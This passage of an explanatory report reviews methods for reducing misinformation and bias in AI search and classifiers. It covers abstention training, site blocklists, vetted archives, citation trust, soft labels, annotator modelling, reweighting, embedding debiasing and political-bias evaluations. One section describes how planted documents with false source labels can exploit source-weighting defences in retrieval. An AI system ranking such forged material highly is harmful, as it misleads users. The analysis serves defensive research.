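When the pages a model finds are no help, the best answer may be none. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to recognise such cases. They sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them from memory and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer, and chose the response to reward in each case:

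| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Model doesn't know it | Correct answer | "I don't know" |

In the bottom right cell, training penalises even a correct answer, because it could only be a lucky guess.

The training uses DPO, the method that learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, but gives extra weight to questions on which memory and passages conflict. Two small added components, one for the model's memory and one for its input with the passages, each divide a total of 1 among three quantities: belief that there is support for an answer (s), belief that there isn't (n), and uncertainty (u). Then

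conflict = s(memory) × n(passages) + n(memory) × s(passages)

training weight = 1 + γ × conflict × (1 − u(passages))

where γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose s, n and u are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for memory and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the passages. The conflict is 0.57, and with γ = 1 the training weight is 1.51. If the passages were too vague to judge, with values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the conflict would be 0.04 and the weight would stay at about 1. Separating disbelief from uncertainty therefore keeps the model from learning much from passages that are merely unclear.

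The Qwen model scored 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines answering well and abstaining well, compared with 0.465 for the best alternative. The Llama model scored 0.604, compared with 0.524. Both still have a lot of room for improvement. The Llama model declined 76% of the questions it should have declined, but the Qwen model declined only 41%, fewer than with the best alternative. The Qwen model's overall gain over that alternative came mainly from answering more questions correctly.

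ERA ignores who published a passage, so it can't learn to distrust a particular outlet. It also has only two possible outputs, an answer or "I don't know". In its reply about Volnoye, Claude reported the claim and said who had made it, which was more useful than either.

### Blocking sites

A blunter method is to keep known propaganda sites out of the search results. GDI wrote in October 2026 that users and AI companies could "reduce or even eliminate" the risk of chatbots spreading state narratives, and it proposed a regularly updated exclusion list. It tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one of the 34 with it.

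The answers changed much less, if at all. Ten of the 34 agreed with the contested claim in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI acknowledges that these numbers are too small to show a difference. The gap is about 9 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 22, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

Blocking could fail because the same claims are available elsewhere. Waight and colleagues, for example, found that most copies of Chinese state-coordinated articles were outside known government and news sites. Blocking may also remove useful information. If TASS and Sputnik are blocked, a model's answer can't point out that they are the only outlets reporting a Russian advance. GDI itself considers it acceptable to draw on state media as long as the answer names the source and puts the claim in context.

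### Vetted collections against the open web

An exclusion list still lets the model use everything else on the web. The opposite approach is to let the model read only approved pages, as the Icelandic service did when it answered questions about the European Union from its own archive. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the archive-based answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of answers based on the open web. The archive articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they couldn't cover much of the 2026 referendum debate. When the system failed to answer from the archive, it nearly always reported that the material was insufficient.

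The archive-based answers were good when the archive covered the question. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of the archive-based ones publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web-based ones. Factual accuracy was about the same, at 89% for the archive and 85% for the web. Einarsson and colleagues describe the choice between the archive and the web as a trade-off between coverage and trust.

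They suggest combining the two. Suppose a service used the archive for the 48.5% of questions it can answer and searched the web for the rest. If 35% of the web answers still had a flagged source, as in the study, about 18% of all answers would have one. The service would also answer slightly more questions than web search alone, because the archive answered a few that the web search did not. Nobody has tested this combination yet. The flags are also the individual opinions of five social science students, and two of them independently flagged a source in only six answers.

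Asking the model to prefer good sources is less effective than controlling the search. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted domains to the model's instructions, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. By contrast, GDI's list removed nearly all the sites on it.

Commercial products also use vetted collections. NewsGuard runs a chatbot that answers only from the 12,000 sites the company rates as reliable, a third of the more than 36,000 it has rated.

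However, reputable sites may become harder to use because many of them bar AI programs. *Is Misinformation More Open* compares websites' robots.txt files, which state what automated programs may read. Reputable news sites barred an average of 15.5 AI programs, while misinformation sites barred fewer than one. The share of reputable sites that barred AI programs rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Some of these programs collect training data instead of fetching pages for live answers, so these figures probably overstate the effect on retrieval. But a developer who wants only reputable sources may increasingly have to pay for them.

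### Do citations help readers?

None of these methods removes every bad source, so readers still need a way to judge answers. Most AI search tools give them links. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how links affect readers' trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got random links taken from other people's questions.

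Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking required only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

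People who checked also trusted the answers less. The experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already doubtful. It also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether readers trusted the right ones. But if a random link raises trust, so will many of the citations that don't support their sentence, which were common in the answers Seo and colleagues audited.

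### Labels on news sources

A label can save readers the trouble of checking a source. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's labels in a randomised field experiment, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. A browser extension placed the labels next to links in people's social media feeds and search results. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them.

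On average, the labels made no clear difference to the quality of the news people read, and they did not reduce false beliefs. One reason may be that two thirds of people already avoided unreliable news sites completely, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *Does presenting credibility labels of journalistic sources affect news consumption*, so labels couldn't reduce their visits. The labels did seem to increase the share of better sources among people who read the most low-quality news. Labels are meant to reach this group, but it is small, so the finding is less certain. In a response published by NewsGuard, Guess suggests that such labels may be too subtle to change the general public's habits and should be one tool among many.

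Labels can also backfire. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* describes an MIT study in which warnings on some articles made people more inclined to believe articles without a warning, whether or not anyone had checked them. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. The effect could matter a lot for chatbots, because most of the sites they cite have no rating, and readers might take the absence of a label as a sign that a site is reliable.

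NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If an answer cites TASS, for example, the reader sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". Most users of the two chatbots won't see the ratings because they would have to pay for the extension, and people who do pay are unlikely to be the ones who read the most unreliable news. The announcement includes no test of whether the ratings change what chatbot users believe.

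A label rates a whole site, so a link to a newspaper with a score of 100 may not support the claim next to it. A high score could make readers even less likely to check.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar site by searching for what others say about it instead of studying the site closely. This habit is called lateral reading. In 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported a study of 499 high-school students in one American school district. Students who had six lessons in lateral reading improved significantly more at judging websites than students in comparable classes without the lessons. The students knew they were taking a test, though, and may not do the same when reading for themselves.

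In a series of experiments published in *Nature* in December 2023, another team led by Aslett found that looking up recent news stories online before judging them made people more likely to believe false ones, especially when the search engine returned low-quality results. Searching therefore works worst in a data void, where it mostly turns up the same claim again. Looking up the publisher instead of the claim may help, but only if someone has written about the publisher.

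These trials involved websites and news stories, not chatbot answers. A chatbot presents one composed answer instead of a page with a visible publisher, so readers may need to check several sources to judge whether to trust it.

### Who draws up the list

Every method that relies on ratings gives power to whoever assigns them. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies while rating Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

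NewsGuard's score for TASS shows that it isn't lenient towards all state media. But its points system could produce the result Sibarium complains about without any political favouritism, because the total counts transparency as well as accuracy. An inaccurate but transparent site can score almost as high as an accurate one that discloses little, and a developer who uses the total to measure accuracy would treat the two almost alike. Using only the criteria for false content and responsible reporting would avoid this problem, though people could still dispute how NewsGuard applies them.

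Einarsson and colleagues similarly worry that public bodies would gain editorial power by restricting a service to approved sources. They discuss two less restrictive options. Independent experts could label sources without controlling the answers, or users could choose which sites a search may draw on. Few people check citations, so most users would probably keep the default setting. Even without an approved list, ranking pages involves an editorial choice, and similarity and popularity are poor guides to accuracy.

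### Small, new and non-English outlets

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give a source of unknown type a weight of 0.35, less than the 0.40 they give a post by an ordinary user. An unclassified local newspaper would therefore rank below a forum comment that matched the question equally well.

Such a penalty can perpetuate itself, because a source that the system never retrieves can't improve its record. The researchers also tried updating the weights after each question, according to how useful the retrieved pages had been. The weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to almost 1, while the weights for blogs, user posts, AI-written pages and unknown sources didn't change, because none of their pages reached the top five.

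One standard way to treat newcomers more fairly is to start them in the middle and let evidence move them:

estimated reliability = (correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2)

A site with no record gets 0.50, one with 9 of 10 claims correct gets 0.83, and one with 95 of 100 correct gets 0.94. For this to work, the system would have to retrieve and check some pages from unrated sites.

Outlets in smaller languages are also harder to check, because there are fewer other sources to compare them with. If state media publish most of the pages on a subject in a language, a method based on agreement will tend to rate state media as reliable and an independent outlet that contradicts them as unreliable.

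### Imitation of trusted formats

A system that gives more weight to certain types of source also gives it to documents falsely labelled as those types. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that planted documents were harder to suppress when they had falsely favourable source labels. In the vaccine example, an AI-written post labelled as a government page would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Its lead over the next page would be 0.05 without source weights and 0.18 with them, so the safeguard would help the mislabelled post.

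The partisan sites in NewsGuard's election audit misled readers in the same way. As Novaknown points out, a voter could see such a site's name in an answer without learning who was behind it. A system that classed these sites as local newspapers would have ranked them higher.

The obvious defence is to take the label from an independent record of who owns a site rather than from the site itself. Einarsson and colleagues mention Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to content. Such a record could help expose a forged Reuters article, but a partisan site can attach a genuine record to its own stories. Checking the site's claims against other sources may not reveal its bias either, because stories that praise only one candidate can all be true.

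## Tests of remedies for biased labels and training data

Developers can reduce a bias that a model has already learned by changing how they use annotators' labels, changing the training text, or editing the trained model. Ranking or blocking web pages does not reduce this learned bias.

### What a two-to-one vote hides

Suppose three people label 300 posts as either hateful or merely offensive, and every post gets two votes for "offensive" and one for "hateful". This can happen in two very different ways:

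| What the dataset keeps | Carla casts every "hateful" vote | The three take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Offensive, 300 times | Offensive, 300 times |
| Spread of labels | 67% offensive, 33% hateful on every post | The same |
| Each person's labels | Carla: 300 hateful. The others: none | 100 hateful each |

A majority vote discards the disagreement among labelers. The spread of labels shows how much they disagreed, but only the individual records show that Carla applies a different standard, and they don't show why. She may belong to the group the posts attack, or she may have misread the instructions.

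Split votes are common in real data. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo studied HateXplain in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). In this set of about 20,000 posts, three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the test posts they disagreed on, 42.6% were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

The workers had also marked the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about hateful versus offensive, more than half of the words either person marked were marked by both. This suggests they noticed the same language but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, although with only three raters per post, some of the disagreements could still be mistakes.

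### Training on the spread of labels

A classifier normally learns from one winning label per item. Developers can instead give it the whole spread, called a soft label, and train it to minimise

−Σ p(label) × log q(label)

where p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the probability the model gives it. The sum is smallest when q equals p, so on a post with a two-to-one vote the model should learn to answer 67% and 33%.

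*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on ambiguous photographs, politeness ratings and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of annotators' answers on all three, reducing the distance by 13% to 32%. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its table implies about 20%.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence judgments and stayed about the same on the other two.

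Label smoothing is a cheaper method that takes a little probability from the majority label and shares it equally among all the labels. With three labels and a smoothing strength of 0.3, the majority label gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether smoothing could replace data on real disagreement, using sentence pairs each judged by 100 people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels based on the annotators' judgments, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.49 with majority labels. Smoothing makes the model less certain about every item but gives it no information about which items are ambiguous.

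The main cost is paying for more labels. Kohli found that about 10 annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the spread of labels, but that the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. Increasing the number of annotators from the usual three to ten for 10,000 items requires 70,000 more labels.

How the model receives the labels also matters when there are few of them. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with methods that show the model single labels in proportion to the annotators' votes. The methods performed about equally with full sets of annotators, but single labels worked better in all 12 comparisons with few annotators. This fits the finding by Ali and colleagues that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than a majority vote did.

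Training on soft labels instead of majority labels did not improve accuracy on HateXplain. With either kind of label, Muhumuza and colleagues' model was right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. They conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that no training method will fix it. But if the test counts the majority label as correct, as is usual, much of the drop is unavoidable. When annotators split two to one on a post, they match the majority label only 67% of the time themselves, and a model that always predicted the minority's label would score zero on such posts.

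*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the 2025 edition of a competition on learning from disagreement. The competition now scores systems on how well they predict the spread of labels and the labels of individual annotators, instead of scoring them against a single correct label.

### Predicting each annotator

A model has to predict each person's labels separately to preserve the difference between Carla and her colleagues. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, describes a model in which one shared component reads the text and each annotator has a small separate output, or head. The heads' predictions can be combined into a majority vote, and the disagreement among them shows how contested the text is. On hate speech, this approach raised the F1 score from 57.3 to 59.5 out of 100. Results on emotion labels were mixed. The separate heads add little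 computation to training because they share most of the model.

Muhumuza and colleagues built a similar model for the 106 HateXplain annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Its accuracy on disputed posts was 54.5%, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary model. On disputed posts labelled "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% to 25%. But the model was less confident when it was wrong about posts split between hateful and offensive, with an average confidence of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary model. A moderator could therefore use low confidence to decide which of these posts to send to a person.

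Averaging the heads' predictions at the end may explain part of the poor result. If 70 heads predict "offensive" and 30 predict "hateful", the average is "offensive", and the minority prediction is lost, as it would be in a vote. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Another option is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both majority voting and a separate model for each annotator, and took less computation than the separate models. However, an annotator who disagrees with everyone fits no group well.

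Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods on 46 datasets and found that the more an annotator disagreed with the others, the larger the errors in predicting that annotator's ratings. The number of items an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. Methods designed to preserve minority views therefore work worst for the people who hold them, and it isn't clear that collecting more labels from those people would be enough to fix this.

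### Letting the developer choose the jury

An accurate prediction for every annotator still leaves open whose prediction should decide. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, the developer makes that choice openly by filling the 12 seats of an imaginary jury, for example with six women and six men, or with specified numbers of Black and conservative members. For each new comment, the system then

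1. draws real annotators from the dataset who fit the seats,
2. predicts how each of them would rate the comment,
3. averages the 12 predictions, and
4. repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

The system learned from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicts a single rating for each comment. A version given only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from modeling individuals. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

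Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the dataset's annotators, who were 74% White, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about.

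The 13.6% shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not whether the new decisions are better. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer could fill the seats with racists, and they recommend publishing the composition of any jury in use. Small groups are also a problem, because a seat for Hispanic conservative men, for example, would represent the predicted opinions of only the 54 in the test data. A company could present the verdict as theirs even though none of them had seen the comment.

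Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automate the choice of whose ratings to use. One part of their system identifies the group a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. The system's error in predicting the target group's average rating was 22% lower than that of a model that ignores who the annotators are. If the first part identifies the wrong group, however, the system uses predicted ratings from the wrong annotators.

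### When demographics improve the prediction

Fleisig and colleagues found that adding annotators' demographics to a model reduced its error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79 on the same five-point toxicity scale. Adding answers to a short survey about the annotators' online experiences helped just as much, and adding both reduced the error to 0.69. This seems to conflict with the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographics barely help when the annotators weren't in the model's training data.

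A further result from Orlikowski and colleagues may explain the difference. When their model's training data included an annotator's labels, demographics helped mainly if that person's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one person, so their model may also have identified individuals. However, it did worse when the researchers gave it identity numbers, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

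The design of the model also matters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with several specialised parts, trained to send each prediction to the two or three parts that best suit the annotator. On a large toxicity dataset, it was more accurate than every alternative tested for every demographic group. On ratings of chatbot safety, where demographics predict little, it did worse than a fine-tuned language model. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on the toxicity data, so no method is a safe default.

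Past behaviour often predicts a person's judgments better than a profile does. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what Reddit users had revealed about themselves to predict whom they would blame in other people's disputes. Demographic details were the most useful kind of disclosure, but five of a user's earlier comments on similar subjects worked better still.

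Demographics can be more useful for predicting a population's average judgment than an individual's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item. Telling trained models about annotators' demographics and having them reason about the effect lowered their accuracy in predicting individual judgments from 58.3% to 56.5%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of an item's annotators, the squared error against the real average fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

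Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to personal quirks averaging out over many people while small group differences remain. Part of the gain may simply come from more varied answers. A model given no information about the annotators will tend to repeat the same yes-or-no answer for all of them, so its average will tend to be near 0 or 1 even when people are divided. Any information that made its answers vary could bring that average closer to the true one.

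### More than one acceptable answer

Preference data can hide agreement as well as disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on what the question means, but a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one.

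Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 questions. For each question, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. At least two answers won a majority on 85 questions (79%). Picking one winner per question made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14. But the three answers had majority support on nearly equal numbers of questions, at 79, 80 and 73.

This shows that choosing a single winning answer can exaggerate a preference, but it is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers, almost exactly what the researchers found.

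Chua and colleagues didn't train a model. Real reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers rather than keeping only one winner, so if people prefer each of two answers half the time, both should get about the same score. But the scores can't show whether everyone finds both answers acceptable or each of two groups rejects the answer the other prefers. Asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would distinguish the two cases.

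### Reweighting, refiltering and swapped pairs

Changing labels can't fix an imbalance in the texts themselves. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw found that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as toxic.

Reweighting corrects this by counting some examples more than others. Kamiran and Calders (2012) give each example the weight

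weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments mention gay people, 60 of those 100 are toxic, and 20% of all comments are toxic. A toxic comment that mentions gay people gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.06 = 0.33, and a harmless one gets 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.04 = 2. After weighting, the toxic share is 20% both among comments that mention gay people and among those that don't. The weighting reduces precision, because the 100 comments now carry about as much information as 60 equally weighted ones.

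Dixon and colleagues added new training examples instead of weighting existing ones, using harmless Wikipedia passages that contained identity terms. They added enough passages to make the terms about as common in toxic text as in harmless text of similar length. The classifier's errors became more even across the terms, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Both methods assume the labels are right. If annotators wrongly marked harmless comments in African American English as toxic, reweighting keeps the wrong labels and only changes how much they count. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several automatic methods for reducing such bias in toxicity detectors and found them of limited use. Relabelling the data to account for dialect worked better, even though a program had produced the new labels.

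Refiltering means rebuilding a pretraining corpus with different rules about what to keep, for example after an audit has found that a list of banned words removed too much text in minority dialects. A looser filter lets more abuse through, but a stricter one can make the model worse at other tasks. Welbl and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind reduced the toxicity of a model's output with several methods, including filtering its training text, but the model then became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Longpre and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models on different selections of text and found that removing toxic pages made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Each new filter requires another pretraining run, so refiltering is the most expensive remedy to test.

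Counterfactual pairs take little work to create. For each sentence, a program adds a copy with the genders or names swapped, so that "the doctor said he was late" also appears as "the doctor said she was late". Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this on systems that identify whom a pronoun refers to. The systems had scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the pronoun matched a stereotype about an occupation than when it didn't. Adding swapped copies and editing the word representations removed the gap on that test without a significant loss on standard tests.

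The method doubles the affected data and handles only the traits that someone has listed. Automatic swaps also produce errors. "Her" should sometimes become "him" and sometimes "his", and a true sentence about a woman giving birth becomes a false one about a man. Swapping names to suggest a different ethnicity is harder still, because names are also associated with age and class.

### Removing a bias direction

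Language models represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found a direction in this space that separates "he" from "she" and similar pairs, and removed it from words that should be neutral:

new vector = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, and w · g measures how far w points in that direction. After the correction, w · g is zero for both "nurse" and "captain". Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies generated automatically from the word vectors to be stereotyped before the correction, and 6% after it.

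In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and used a program to sort their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. With a second method, which limits gender information during training, the match was still 85.6%.

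For example, suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for something correlated with it, such as how often the word appears near "caring". "Nurse" might be (−0.6, −0.5), "receptionist" (−0.5, −0.6), "captain" (0.5, 0.6) and "boss" (0.4, 0.5). Setting the first number to zero makes all four words score as unbiased, but the second number still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "boss". A hiring program that uses the vectors could still treat the two pairs differently.

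Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, tested eight language models trained to avoid prejudice. The models did well when asked directly about stereotypes, but they showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when they had to pair words or choose between people for a task.

Earlier work had found that simply instructing a language model not to discriminate removed bias from its hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added ordinary details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a limit on how many candidates could advance. Despite the instruction, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. A developer testing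 only for bias against Black or female candidates would have missed these differences.

Karvonen and Marks then neutralised directions for race and gender inside open models while the models ran. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability. This looks much better than the results for word vectors, partly because they measured actual decisions. But the method requires access to a model's internal workings, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Someone also has to identify a direction for each trait, so directions for race and gender would do nothing about a bias against older applicants.

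### How developers test for political bias

Political slant is harder to remove because there is no agreed neutral point, so developers first have to decide what to measure. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

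- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported political bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. That total includes answers on nonpolitical topics such as recipes. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased.

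Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the same request for the Republican one. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic published the questions and the grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

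Testing in pairs removes the need for a neutral point, but it measures only symmetry. Two equally poor essays would pass, as would two equally confident essays on a question where the evidence clearly favours one side. In both companies' tests, one of the company's own models did the main grading, and the questions mostly concern American politics.

Outside tests have produced less favorable results. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the slant of answers from 24 models. Participants perceived nearly all the leading models as leaning left on many questions. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, when newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed on neutrality in a clear direction, that direction was also usually left. These tests used different questions and standards from the companies' own, so the results don't contradict the companies' figures. But users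 may still see a slant in a model that gets a low bias score on its developer's test.

### Whose judgment should count

Every remedy needs a target, and people disagree about what it should be. Suppose a site has to label the comment "They should all go home when the harvest is over", which is about seasonal farm workers. The votes below are invented:

| Who decides | Harmless | Offensive | Hateful | Label |
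|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hired annotators, by majority | 1 | 2 | 0 | Offensive |
| 1,000 representative adults | 520 | 330 | 150 | Harmless |
| 100 seasonal workers | 20 | 25 | 55 | Hateful |
| Five experts applying the site's rules | 4 | 1 | 0 | Harmless |

The first row is standard practice, which assumes that there is one correct label and that dissent is mostly error. That works for questions of fact, but the "correct" label for this comment could depend on which three people labeled it.

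A representative sample has a democratic appeal and reduces the influence of the hiring pool. But if seasonal workers are 1% of adults, only about ten of them will be in the survey, too few to change the result even if they all vote the same way. Singh and colleagues would keep the full spread of answers as the target, which preserves the view of the 15% who find the comment hateful, but the site still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

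Fleisig and colleagues argue that the people a comment targets should usually judge it, because they bear the harm and are more likely to understand it. But someone has to decide who counts as targeted, and in a dispute between two religious groups, each may regard itself as the victim. Members of a group also disagree with each other, as 45 of the 100 workers do here. Muhumuza and colleagues want more annotators from the affected communities, but warn that the work exposes those annotators to abuse aimed at themselves. They ask for fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support as a minimum.

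Experts are more consistent and can cite a rule to explain their decisions, but the rule may be flawed. In this example, the experts clear the comment because the site's rules protect nationality and religion but not occupation. In-house experts and the crowd's majority disagreed about a third of the time on the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied.

Some of these disputes arise because one label is used to answer several questions. Experts can judge whether the comment breaks a written rule, a survey can estimate how many people it would offend, and farm workers are best placed to say whether it hurts them. A dataset could include all three answers so that each developer can choose among them, but this requires keeping individual labels with some information about who gave them. Such records can make annotators identifiable, as the rare profiles in Orlikowski and colleagues'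 data show, so the people whose views a majority vote would hide may also face the greatest privacy risk.
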